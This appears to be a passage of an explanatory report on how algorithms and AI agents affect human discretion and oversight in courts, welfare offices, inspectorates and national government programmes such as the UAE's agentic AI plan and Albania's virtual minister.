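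A randomised trial can show more clearly whether a risk score changes decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports what it describes as the first such trial in a real court. A judge received a risk score and recommendation in some randomly selected cases and not in others, and this had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The judge agreed with the recommendation 70% of the time, according to *Man and machine* (2026), but agreement is a poor measure of influence because a judge and a tool can reach the same answer independently.

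### The outcomes nobody sees

None of this shows whether judges are right to override the tool, which is difficult to find out. If a judge jails someone whom the tool would have released, nobody can observe whether that person would have fled. A researcher who studies only released defendants is limited to people whom judges had already picked as safe.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, using 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Judges worked in shifts, so defendants were assigned to them almost at random, and lenient and strict judges saw similar people. In an invented example, 10% of released low-scoring defendants misbehave when judges release 80% of them, and 11% misbehave when judges release 90%. Extending the line suggests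 12% for a judge who released everyone. Without this method, the data could show only that somewhere between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

The comparison also has to separate skill from leniency, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A judge who overrode the algorithm only because she wanted more people released would do exactly as well as it did, while one who was better at spotting risky defendants would do better.

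Judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by released defendants 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, above the rate under the algorithm. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than chance.

The better and worse judges had similar backgrounds and experience, except that the better ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, the better judges said they gave weight to mental health, drug problems and money, which the algorithm did not consider, while the worse ones gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

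This is the best evidence on real overrides, but it offers little evidence on the value of meeting the defendant, because the judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted under five minutes. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports a more cautious estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of judges in New York make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. His figure is a minimum and measures something different, so the two results do not conflict.

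Judges' concern for their reputations can also affect how they use algorithmic recommendations. Alex Albright used a natural experiment in which only some bail cases came with a recommendation. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%, possibly because a judge who follows the tool takes less of the blame if the defendant reoffends. Elections push judges toward detention. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova and colleagues found that judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then returned to normal. Misconduct hardly changed, so voters influenced judges' decisions without getting better predictions.

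### Prosecution and courts in China

Chinese courts use software partly to make judges' rulings more uniform. The South China Morning Post reported in 2022 that judges had to consult an AI system on every case, and that a judge who rejected its recommendation had to explain why in writing. That December, the Supreme People's Court declared that AI must not decide cases, that its output was only for reference, and that judges remained responsible. Since 2024, courts in Shenzhen have used a language model for tasks from filing a case to drafting the judgment.

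Judges under these rules have formal authority, but disagreeing takes more work than agreeing and leaves a record for their superiors. This could restrain corrupt or careless judges, but it could equally discourage those who think the usual sentence is unjust. The leadership would be able to identify those judges from their written explanations.

Less is known about prosecution. The same newspaper reported in 2021 that researchers working with a Shanghai prosecutors' office had built a program that could identify eight common crimes and propose charges with 97% accuracy. "Accuracy" presumably means agreement with prosecutors' past decisions. One of the crimes was "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a vague offence that the authorities also use against dissidents, so a program that copied past charges perfectly would also copy the charges against dissidents. It is unclear how widely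 prosecutors adopted the program.

### Inconsistency, mercy and refusal

This evidence can be read as showing that human discretion mostly adds noise and prejudice. The case for that reading is fairly strong for bail, because the law in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied gives judges a single aim, to release most people while limiting misconduct before trial. There is little reason to protect the discretion of a judge who does worse at this than a simple points system and jails people because of something a stranger did. Slightly more than half of all overrides were also harsher than the tool's recommendation. The tool recommended detention in about 16% of cases and judges softened 54% of those recommendations, but they toughened 12% of the far more numerous recommendations to release.

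However, replacing the judges with an algorithm would not remove prejudice. In New York City, a sophisticated machine-learning model discriminated against Black defendants even though its training data included neither race nor ethnicity. Replacing every judge would also lose the 10% who outperform the algorithm. A court can't keep those judges and overrule the rest, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to reliably identify the better ones. Teaching all judges to ask about mental health and money looks more practical.

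The other reading is that discretion allows for mercy and context, which count as errors when decisions are judged by predictive accuracy. This is more convincing for sentencing, because *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* points out that judges there have to balance retribution and mercy. The Virginia judges who were lenient with young offenders were not necessarily bad at predicting crime. An earlier version of the study by Stevenson and Doleac connects their leniency with a long tradition of treating the young as less to blame. The designers of the score had in effect decided whether a 19-year-old should serve longer because 19-year-olds reoffend more, which is a question about the goals of sentencing.

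Discretion also lets people refuse an improper order, which none of these studies measures. ICE once had a tool that recommended releasing some of the immigrants the agency arrested. Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had changed the software to recommend detention every time. Officers could still override the recommendation, but nobody had to persuade each officer to detain everyone.

In February 2025, the Justice Department ordered prosecutors in Manhattan to drop corruption charges against New York's mayor. The acting head of the office, Danielle Sassoon, refused and resigned, and several colleagues also left. The department eventually found people to sign the request, but the refusals had made the order public. The judge permanently dismissed the charges, so the government could not revive them later to put pressure on the mayor. If the law had allowed software to draft and file the request,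 the department would not have needed a prosecutor to agree.

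## What caseworkers and citizens say about their own control

Court files and agency records show what officials did with a machine's advice, but rarely what they thought they were free to do, so researchers and journalists have asked them directly. They have also asked members of the public how they feel about being governed with AI. The answers are useful, although people can be wrong about how much control they have.

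### Where discretion goes

In *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, Goldsmith and Yang (2025) argue that AI mostly shifts discretion to different tasks and people rather than simply reducing it. Once software handles the routine steps, officials still have to interpret its output, deal with cases that don't fit, and supervise the process. Goldsmith and Yang find this discretion among front-line staff and their managers as well as among system designers, where Bovens and Zouridis had found it.

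In one example from Sweden, software took over routine eligibility assessments, which gave caseworkers in Malmö time for more follow-up meetings with clients. This may well be a better use of their time. But discretion over what to discuss at a meeting is worth less to a client than discretion over who qualifies, and a sympathetic caseworker can't do much for someone the software has already found ineligible.

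Managers also benefit because software can compare every decision with the rules and flag departures immediately. Goldsmith and Yang think officials could therefore become both freer and more accountable. That is possible, but their paper is conceptual and illustrates the idea with selected cases, without measuring freedom or accountability. They also cite a Dutch study in which a monitoring system recorded social workers' decisions but not how much discretion the workers had used. A manager relying on such a system could have a complete record of an office's decisions without knowing whether anyone had thought about them.

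Monitoring can also make discretion unpleasant to use. According to *Predictive Algorithms in the Delivery of Public Employment Services* (Körtner and Bonoli, 2021), employment caseworkers in Denmark collectively rejected a tool that predicted clients' prospects because they were uncomfortable having to justify decisions that went against it. Caseworkers in Canada also objected to a similar system, but because they wanted to judge a client's attitude in person. One said, "I deal with people, not statistics".

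### Extra meetings for easier clients

A Swiss experiment shows that a tool can change how officials use their discretion without taking any away. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, studied 86 caseworkers and 3,183 job seekers in the canton of Fribourg in 2013 and 2014. After the first meeting, the caseworker recorded some information about the client and estimated how long they would be out of work. An algorithm also predicted this, and the caseworker saw its prediction in a randomly selected half of cases. The aim was for caseworkers to give early help to people likely to be unemployed for a long time.

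Caseworkers gave more attention to people with good prospects. When the algorithm predicted a short spell of unemployment, caseworkers who saw the prediction were more likely to arrange a second meeting within 30 days. These clients lowered the wage they would accept and left unemployment sooner, but did not end up in worse-paid jobs. Caseworkers hardly changed their use of sanctions and training programmes.

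In the later analysis, when caseworkers could not see the algorithm's prediction, they did not hold more meetings with the people they themselves expected to find work quickly. This is evidence against what economists call cream-skimming, in which caseworkers pick easy clients to improve their placement figures. Körtner and Bonoli suggested that explanation in 2021, when they discussed an earlier report on the project.

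Arni and Körtner think the caseworkers were trying to avoid blame. If a client is still unemployed after eight months, a supervisor can't easily tell whether the caseworker was lazy or the case was hard. But if the algorithm had predicted two months, the caseworker looks bad. Caseworkers therefore have a reason to put effort into cases where the prediction is demanding but achievable, and the effect was largest where the caseworker also expected a short spell of unemployment. Caseworkers can have this motive without formal targets. In a Swiss survey, only 23% of caseworkers had written targets linked to their office's performance index, but supervisors discussed the measures informally with another 57%. Still, Arni and Körtner inferred the motive from behaviour, and other motives could produce the same pattern.

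The algorithm was also very inaccurate, explaining less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own estimates. In the 1,174 cases where caseworkers gave a second estimate about three months later, those who had seen the algorithm's predictions revised their estimates only slightly more than those who hadn't. Many of these caseworkers could truthfully have said that the tool didn't influence them much. They kept all their legal powers and nobody disobeyed an instruction, yet the canton got roughly the opposite of the policy it wanted.

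### Two groups of Spanish inspectors

Spain's National Institute of Social Security has used two machine-learning algorithms since 2018 to pick out people on sick leave who might be fit to work. *Spain's AI Doctor*, by Lighthouse Reports, draws on over a dozen interviews, including some with ministry officials and others with medical inspectors who use the algorithms' scores. One inspector said that even those who worked with the system every day could not explain what it was. Another said that having more staff would help more. Senior officials conceded that the algorithms were "not accurate". An inspector in this position can still examine the patient but has no good way to decide how much weight to give the score.

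Inspectors in the regional government of Valencia described the opposite experience with SALER, a system that flags possible irregularities in contracts and grants. Criado, Valero and Villodre interviewed three inspectors, two developers and a politician for a study published in 2020. All six found the system's results easy to understand. SALER applied simple rules, and the inspectors had helped write the questions, such as which contracts one person had made in a certain period. The inspectors treated an alert like a tip from a colleague or a trade union and checked it before accepting it.

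Both sets of interviews have weaknesses. Inspectors who talk to journalists may be unhappier than their colleagues, while the three in Valencia were among the most active users of a system they had helped to design. Officials in other departments, whose work SALER examined, were less comfortable with it, and some saw it as a "big brother". The Valencia inspectors' confidence also applied to only part of the job, since checking every alert prevents false accusations but doesn't reveal irregular contracts that produced no alert.

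Even officials who understand a tool may be afraid to contradict it. *The algorithmic state and the abdication of human judgement* is a qualitative study of two Spanish risk assessment systems: VioGén, which police use to protect victims of domestic violence, and RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons use to assess inmates. It attributes professionals' neglect of their own judgement partly to automation bias and partly to pressure to act defensively. This pressure resembles the fear of blame that Arni and Körtner propose as an explanation, but it led officials in Spain to follow the tool and those in Fribourg to try to beat their tool's prediction.

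### Citizens as the principal

Citizens also delegate to these systems, though less directly. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) applies principal-agent theory to AI in public administration and treats the public as the ultimate principal. The standard theory assumes that agents may neglect a task because they have interests of their own. Wuttke and colleagues argue that AI can cause a similar problem without any intentions, because biased data or a badly defined goal can make its output differ from what the principal wanted.

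They identify three ways the principal can lose control. The first is poor assessability, where the principal struggles to understand how the agent reached its decisions, as the sick-leave inspectors did. The second is dependency, where the principal can no longer take the work back. For example, a tax office that has dismissed its assessors may know that its software is wrong but have nobody to do the job instead. The third is poor contestability, where people cannot challenge a decision and get it corrected.

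Wuttke and colleagues worry that the success of AI systems will make these problems worse, which they call "failure by success". An AI system that works well saves money, so the government uses it more widely and employs fewer people who know how to do the work. By the time a serious fault appears, the government may be unable to return to the old method.

The framework applies to both ministers and citizens. Both want to know what the system is doing, and neither benefits if the state can't function without one supplier. But their interests can differ on contestability, because a minister in a hurry may be happy with decisions that citizens find hard to challenge.

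### More trust and less control

To test the public's reaction, Wuttke and colleagues surveyed 1,198 people from a British online panel. The sample resembled the population in age, sex and political affiliation but was not random. Participants read three short descriptions of government at work, one about tax, one about welfare and one about bail, and answered the same questions after each.

The researchers randomly varied how the government did the work. In one version of the tax description, officials checked returns by hand, which was slow and led to mistakes. In another, AI checked each return in seconds, so refunds came sooner and costs fell. The other three versions described the same benefits and added a problem:

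- **Dependency:** the office had laid off many auditors, and those who remained could not find the cause of errors.
- **Contestability:** officials approved most assessments unread, and AI also handled the first review of objections.
- **Assessability:** the manufacturer would not disclose how it had trained the system, which gave no reasons for its decisions.

Participants rated their agreement with four statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The two that measured trust were that the government always acts in citizens' best interests and that it makes "quick and good decisions". The two that measured loss of control were that "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" and that "anonymous forces" make the decisions affecting the participant's life. The table shows the average scores across the three policy areas.

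| Version | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| AI with benefits | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| AI with benefits and dependency | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| AI with benefits and poor contestability | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| AI with benefits and poor assessability | 2.7 | 5.4 |

Reading only about the benefits of AI made people trust the government more but also feel that they had less control over it. Reading about any of the three problems lowered trust below its level in the human version and greatly increased the feeling of lost control. Between 66% and 71% of participants who read about a problem wanted the state to use less AI.

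The results for welfare were less clear. The benefits of AI raised trust most there, by 0.67 points, perhaps because the human version described people in urgent need waiting weeks for money. The sense of lost control rose by only 0.23 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.056). Dependency and difficulty contesting decisions didn't clearly reduce trust either.

The study's design explains part of the increase in trust. The human versions were unflattering, and one of the two statements used to measure trust was about whether the government makes quick decisions. People who had just read that AI made the office faster would naturally agree more with that statement. The design doesn't explain the loss of control as easily, because the benefits version didn't mention weaker appeals or secretive officials.

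It is also unclear how much of the reaction to the three problems was a reaction to AI, because no version described human officials with the same faults. Human offices can have these faults too, as when Dutch parents lost their childcare benefits without being given reasons. The descriptions were also strongly worded. The tax version about contestability referred to "an anonymous machine", which is very close to the "anonymous forces" in the question that followed. The survey is only weak evidence for the "failure by success" prediction, because it took most people under seven minutes and can't show how they would feel after ten years of prompt refunds.

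### Feeling in control and being in control

The British participants reported how much control they felt they had, and their actual control may have been quite different. In the version with only the benefits of AI, everyone kept the right to object. The welfare system also told applicants which documents were missing, which would have helped them get the right decision. A real applicant might therefore feel less in control but have more influence over the result.

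The reverse happens too. The Australians who confirmed their employer's annual total under Robodebt probably thought they were answering a routine letter, but they were letting the department average their income. A government can also easily create a feeling of control by having an official sign each decision. This presumably reassures people until they learn that the official doesn't read the files, as participants did in the contestability version.

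In a pretest with 301 people, those who read that decisions were hard to contest agreed 0.9 points less that they could effectively challenge an unfair decision. People who doubt they can challenge a decision may not appeal even where appeals work well, so the office would hear about fewer of its mistakes.

Officials' reports need similar care. Surveys that ask civil servants how often they check or overrule AI output are hard to find, and a high rate could mean that staff are vigilant, that staff are stubborn, or that the tool is bad. Staff may also be right to overrule an accurate tool. Sweden's employment service uses one that recommends support for the job seekers at greatest risk of long-term unemployment, but Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, points out that these are not necessarily the people whom a programme would help most. Whether a caseworker was right to choose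 someone else depends on whether the service should prioritise the people at greatest risk or those it can help most.

Officials are more believable when they say they lack control than when they say they have it. An inspector who says she can't explain a score is probably right, but the caseworkers in Fribourg could have sincerely said that they made their own decisions and still been wrong. An agency that wanted to know whether its staff had effective control would have to test it, for example by giving an official a wrong decision to correct and checking whether the right amount reached the claimant's bank account.

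## National programmes to hand government work to AI agents

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) probably has the most ambitious national programme for AI agents. Its government has announced targets, issued a law and reported millions of automatic transactions, but none of this shows whether officials can correct a wrong decision.

### Half of the government in two years

In April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. He said the agents were for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The government would assess ministers and directors general on how well and how fast they made the change.

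The cabinet approved the first services in May, in four groups for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. The announcement, Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, did not name any of the services. The cabinet also approved training in AI agents for 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits. Nine technology companies, including Microsoft, Google Cloud and Accenture, will help with the training, according to *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026). These companies know a lot about using AI but have little commercial reason to teach officials when not to use it.

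In November the UAE cabinet approved a strategy and a shared platform called FedAI, where agencies can build, run and share agents. Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*, reports that two days later 17 companies and other partners had joined. A shared platform could make the agents easier to control, because one team could inspect or stop an agent in any ministry. It could also spread a faulty component to many ministries at once.

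Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) lists the strategy's targets. The government wants to cut the time needed to carry out operations and develop strategies by at least half, and to improve the "quality and accuracy" of its output by 90%. The second target is hard to interpret. An office that already gets 97% of its decisions right can't become 90% more accurate, though it could reduce its errors from 3% to 0.3%. It would have to measure its errors before and after the change to know whether it had done so.

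The main target is also vague about what counts towards the half. The federal government offers 1,633 digital services, so it could convert the 817 simplest and leave every difficult one to officials. The wording has become weaker too. In April the plan was for agents to execute and decide autonomously, but the November strategy refers to models "supported by" agents. An official who uses an agent to collect documents and then decides the case alone might meet the later description but not the earlier one.

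### What the decree-law allows

On 8 December 2026 the Emirati press reported a federal decree-law that lets federal bodies use AI systems to carry out their legal functions and make decisions without waiting for the government to amend each law (Al Amir, 2026, *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*). The law generally permits this unless another law expressly forbids it, whereas Germany's general rule requires a specific legal provision for full automation.

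The fullest account of the UAE's decree-law on AI in federal bodies is Al Bayan's *الإمارات.. مرسوم بقانون اتحادي لتنظيم استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الجهات الاتحادية* (2026). Under the law, an agency that uses AI keeps its legal powers and remains responsible for the result. Software may analyse a case and recommend an outcome, but it may not exercise discretion in the agency's place. People must review or oversee its output to a degree that suits the use, the risk and the system's autonomy. The law permits different forms of oversight, so a human on the loop would presumably be enough for some decisions.

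If AI plays a substantial part in preparing a decision with legal effects for a particular person, the agency must tell that person, subject to confidentiality and security. People keep their existing legal rights to complain and appeal, but the decree-law doesn't seem to create any new right of appeal.

The law leaves a large gap. It covers systems that can choose a course of action on their own or carry out steps using other software, but excludes uses that only generate content, analyse information or make suggestions. Suppose an inspector can fine a company between 1,000 and 50,000 dirhams. The law would apply if an agent opened the case, gathered the evidence and recommended a fine of 40,000. It apparently wouldn't apply if a simpler program only suggested the amount, even if the inspector accepted every suggestion, so the company would have no right under this law to learn about the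 program. The EU's top court closed a similar gap when it treated a credit score as the decision itself.

Agencies could also get around the ban on automated discretion by removing the discretion. A ministry that may consider a company's circumstances could instead be required to apply a formula. The Dutch did something similar with speeding fines, and drivers could no longer get a reduction because a road sign was missing. A formula makes decisions more predictable and bribery harder, so this will sometimes be an improvement. But the ministry would be changing the rule to suit the software, and a minister with a deadline has an obvious reason to do so.

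### Rewards for speed and duties to check

Each agency must assess and classify the risks of its own systems before and during use, and the classification helps determine how much human review they need. Each minister heads the team introducing agents in their ministry and is rated partly on speed. These teams also set targets and choose the indicators of progress. A minister who classifies a system as risky must therefore provide more human review and may get a worse rating.

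The target for saving time could directly limit human review. In an invented example, an official takes 60 minutes to decide a permit application. An agent takes one minute, but checking its work properly takes 40, so the ministry saves only 19 minutes. To halve the original time, the check could take at most 29 minutes. The ministry could also meet the target by properly checking a random half of the applications, which would bring the average to 21 minutes per application. It would learn more about its error rate this way than from hurried checks on every application, but no official would review the other half.

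The government has some protection against haste because it plans to introduce agents in phases and assess their performance and impact as it goes. Ministers also have a reason to be careful, since they would presumably suffer for a public failure they were responsible for. The value of the assessments depends largely on whether assessors look for wrong decisions as carefully as they count converted services. Experts quoted in Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* (2026) warned in June that policy documents had to be turned into working controls. The decree-law leaves most details to regulations the cabinet has yet to issue, so the cabinet, which set the deadline, will also decide how strict the checks are.

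Citizens have few ways to influence that choice. Half of the 40 members of the Federal National Council, the country's parliament, are appointed, and the council can't block legislation. Close to nine in ten residents are foreigners and can't vote. The programme could therefore give the rulers better control of their ministries while doing little for the people those ministries govern.

### What the software decides today

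The best evidence of current practice comes from the labour ministry, which issues work permits. Its AI system checks passports, contracts, photographs and other details. The ministry says the system has processed more than 11 million transactions and cut the review time for each from about ten minutes to less than one minute (Rasheed, 2026, *UAE labour market*). The ministry also reported that about 13 million transactions were completed without human intervention between January and 10 December 2025.

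The 13 million transactions came before the programme for AI agents, which began in April 2026. Checking whether a passport number matches a contract doesn't require an agent, so much of the ministry's automation may use older technology. A "transaction" can also be far less than a decision. The ministry later reported about 16 million digital transactions for the first half of 2026 (Al Bayan, *الموارد البشرية والتوطين" تنجز 16 مليون معاملة رقمية خلال النصف الأول*, 2026), but a digital transaction may still involve an official.

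The reported figures cover volume and speed, but not wrongful refusals or successful complaints. Officials could get a good estimate of how often the system is wrong by reviewing a random 1% of the 11 million transactions. At ten minutes each, that would take about ten people working for a year. Reviewing every transaction would take about 1.8 million hours, or roughly 1,000 people working for a year.

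Work-permit quotas, which determine how many workers a company may bring in, look more like real decisions. Companies can now get one automatically. The decree-law clearly allows this if the ministry calculates quotas from a fixed formula. If the law gives the ministry a choice, an official must make that choice, and the software may only recommend a number.

The ministry also uses AI to decide which workplaces to inspect. Its teams made about 212,000 visits in the first half of 2026 and found 15% fewer companies breaking labour law than in the same period of 2025. The ministry presents this as a success. Employers may be behaving better, but the software could also be sending inspectors to the wrong places, since better targeting should, other things being equal, lead them to more offenders. Visits to some randomly chosen companies would help to show which explanation is right.

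The UAE's industry ministry has cut some transactions from five days to five minutes, after a trial with 12 of the country's largest factories. *UAE revolutionises industrial transactions with AI* (Rasheed, 2026) describes software that identifies the permits an investor needs, checks information and helps complete the steps within approved rules. Government approvals still apply. The ministry says its staff save 14,600 working hours a year. That equals the hours of about eight full-time employees, which suggests the change is useful but still small. The ministry is preparing the same services for Mira, an assistant through which people should be able to use federal services from March 2027.

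Individual emirates have their own projects. Emirates 24|7's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) lists Abu Dhabi's AutoGov, licence renewals in Ajman and an assistant at Dubai's transport authority as examples of AI that performs tasks as well as answering questions. Dubai has also started a programme to assess hundreds of possible uses of AI across 33 government bodies, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026). The decree-law covers federal bodies, so these projects probably need their own rules.

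### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister for public procurement to Diella, software represented by an animated woman in traditional dress. He promised that government tenders would become completely free of corruption. Diella had started that year as an assistant on the state's online portal, where it helped people obtain documents. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) had built it with Microsoft.

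Diella had much less legal power than its title suggested. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running a virtual minister, so a human politician kept the formal authority. The opposition still called the arrangement unconstitutional. Rama said that ministries would hand decisions on tenders to Diella step by step, but this plan does not show that Diella had awarded any contracts. Reuters reported at the time that the government had not explained what human oversight there would be or how it would prevent people from manipulating the system.

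In December 2025 the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, reported that AKSHI's director and deputy director were under house arrest because prosecutors suspected them of rigging public tenders. The allegations, which had not led to convictions, concerned the officials' conduct and not a decision by Diella. They are still awkward for a government that wanted to remove corruption by handing tenders to that agency's software.

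A corrupt official can rig a tender by writing the specification to favour one company, without touching the software that scores the bids. Suppose a ministry wants a new payroll system and requires bidders to have completed three similar projects in Albania, which only one company has done. Software that worked correctly would apply the requirement and choose that company. AI could help by comparing thousands of specifications and flagging those that only one company could meet, provided somebody outside the ministry received the warnings.

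### Drafting and cutting regulations

Governments also use AI to help make policy. In September 2026 the Emirati cabinet approved an adviser made up of 32 AI assistants, which will analyse policies and legislation, make recommendations and follow up on ministers' decisions (Al Amir, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, 2026). The labour ministry has a model that simulates how a policy would affect wages and employment. One official summed up the approach as "Human leads, AI enables" at a workshop on using agents for strategy and policy (ANI, *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, 2026).

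In the United States, officials have tried using AI both to remove and to write regulations. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 on a tool from the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team. According to a slide presentation, the tool would examine about 200,000 federal regulations, and the team expected to eliminate half of them. The housing department had already used it on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks; a lawyer spending an hour on each section would have needed about 27 weeks. One housing department employee said the tool had misread the law several times.

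The news organisation ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that the rules only had to be "good enough". The department regulates aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains, so a badly drafted rule could get people killed. But such rules often take years to write, and people can also die during the delay.

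The problem with Zerzan's approach is that drafting involves policy choices as well as wording. Suppose a law requires lorry drivers to have "adequate" rest between shifts, and a model generates a draft that requires ten hours. Nine hours would be cheaper for haulage companies, and eleven might prevent some crashes. The draft also has to specify whether time spent waiting at a warehouse counts as rest, and whether small firms get an exemption. A minister who reads a two-page summary may approve the draft without noticing these choices.

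Drafting rules therefore counts as implementation only when people with the authority to make the important choices have already made them. Turning a settled policy into consistent legal language probably qualifies, but choosing the number of hours doesn't, even if the same document contains both. A minister could keep more control by asking the model for several versions, with the costs and likely effects of each, and by having another team look for options the model left out. That would take longer than 20 minutes, but much less time than the usual process.

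The problem predates AI, since civil servants have always made many of these choices for ministers. But AI can increase how much one office produces. A department that used to send its minister five draft rules a month could send fifty, and the minister would have no more time to read them.

American law provides a check after a rule is drafted. Agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and explain their decision. They also have to give reasons for repealing a rule. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the Transportation Department's repeal of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because the department had not adequately explained it. This protection is weaker if a model can write a plausible explanation for whatever an agency has already decided. If somebody sues, the courts can still examine whether the evidence supports the explanation.

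British prime minister Keir Starmer said in March 2025 that nobody should spend substantive time on a task that digital tools or AI could do better, faster and to the same standard. This is sensible for copying data between forms but harder to apply to review. If AI became better than officials at finding mistakes in AI-drafted decisions, the principle would seem to rule out human reviewers as well. That might reduce errors, but it would also remove people who could refuse an improper instruction. Starmer's test covers quality and speed, so a government that wants officials to be able to refuse would have to protect that ability separately.

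Britain has also used a government AI tool called Consult to sort public responses to proposed rules into themes. The Scottish government first used it in 2025, on more than 2,000 responses about regulating cosmetic procedures. The British government said the results were nearly identical to those of officials. Sorting comments is more clerical than choosing a rule, but one unusual comment that identifies a serious flaw may matter more than a theme with 500 supporters.

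### More letters than officials can read

Some of the pressure to automate comes from outside government. A language model can write a detailed application or complaint in seconds, while an official may need hours to answer it. A 2026 study identified 84 possible cases of AI-written applications and complaints flooding public services. Such cases are hard to confirm because offices can't reliably tell whether AI wrote a letter, and complaints may also rise because the service has got worse.

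Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 objections a month and spends two hours on each. If AI makes objections so easy to write that the office gets 3,000, the same staff have only 40 minutes for each. The office could triple its staff, let the queue grow, or have AI read the objections. A manager without extra money will probably choose the AI. The office might begin by using it only for summaries, but an official with 40 minutes will be tempted to decide from the summary alone.

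Many of the extra letters will come from people with good cases. With AI's help, someone who reads poorly or is too ill to fill in a long form may be able to object for the first time. Under Robodebt, such help could have let more recipients explain that averaging had misrepresented their income. An office could also use AI to group its letters and notice that, say, 400 people were describing the same mistake, which a few tired officials might miss.

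Governments can slow the flow of complaints by charging fees, shortening deadlines or requiring people to appear in person. These measures would work against someone who sends a hundred copies of the same complaint, but they would also stop a sick claimant with a valid complaint.

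## Whether economic planning can be automated once people set the goals

The Emirati programme, like most of its kind, assumes that people can set the goals and leave machines to work out how to meet them. Economists have debated this assumption for about a century, because a planned economy would depend on it completely. In such an economy, the government decides what consumers should receive, and planners work out what every mine and factory must produce. If software could do the planners' work, ministers would only have to choose the goals.

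### A plan for two industries

Suppose an economy has two industries, one making fuel (good 1) and the other making machines (good 2). Making one unit of fuel takes 0.2 units of fuel and 0.4 units of machines. Making one unit of machines takes 0.3 units of fuel and 0.1 units of machines. The government wants consumers to get 50 units of fuel and 20 units of machines.

It can't simply order 50 and 20, because making those amounts would use up 22 units of machines, more than the whole output. The industries have to cover their own needs and each other's as well. If x₁ is the total output of fuel and x₂ the total output of machines, then

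x₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 50

x₂ = 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 20.

Collecting terms gives 0.8x₁ − 0.3x₂ = 50 for fuel and −0.4x₁ + 0.9x₂ = 20 for machines. Multiplying the fuel equation by three and adding the machine equation gives 2x₁ = 170, so x₁ = 85 and x₂ = 60. At these outputs, the fuel industry uses 17 units of fuel and the machine industry uses 18, which leaves the required 50 of the 85 for consumers. The two industries use 34 and 6 units of machines, which leaves the required 20 of the 60.

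The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method, known as input–output analysis. For any number of industries, the plan is x = (I − A)⁻¹d, where A is the table of input requirements, d is the deliveries to consumers, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number one. In a test reported in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026), a computer did this calculation for 2,600 sectors in 0.008 seconds.

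The calculation can't establish whether consumers should get 50 units of fuel and 20 machines, or whether the reported input requirements are accurate. Suppose the machine industry's managers say they need 0.4 units of fuel per machine when they need only 0.3. Planned output rises to about 94.6 units of fuel and 64.3 machines, and the managers receive 6.4 units of fuel they don't need. The equations still balance with the false figure, so a faster computer would not detect the lie.

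### A century of argument about prices

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that socialist planners could not calculate rationally. The two-industry economy has one recipe for each good, but real factories can choose among many recipes for the same good. A pump can have a copper casing or an aluminium one, and the better choice depends on what else people could do with the copper. In a market, the price of copper is a rough measure of its value in those other uses. If the state owns all the mines and factories, nobody buys or sells copper, so it has no market price, and Mises thought planners would have no sensible way to compare the two pumps.

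Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, agreed that planners needed prices but thought they could find them by trial and error. A planning board would announce a price for copper. If factories asked for 1,000 tonnes and the mines offered 800, the board would raise the price and try again until the amounts matched. As Fernández Salguero points out, this was already an algorithm in outline, although Lange proposed it before there were computers to run it.

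Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian, replied that the main problem was knowledge. As *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) reconstructs his view, no single mind ever has all the knowledge needed to allocate resources well. People in different places hold pieces of it, and it often goes out of date before anyone can collect it. Some of it is unspoken, like a mechanic's sense that an engine sounds wrong. Some doesn't exist until firms compete, since nobody knows how many people want a new product until a firm tries to sell it.

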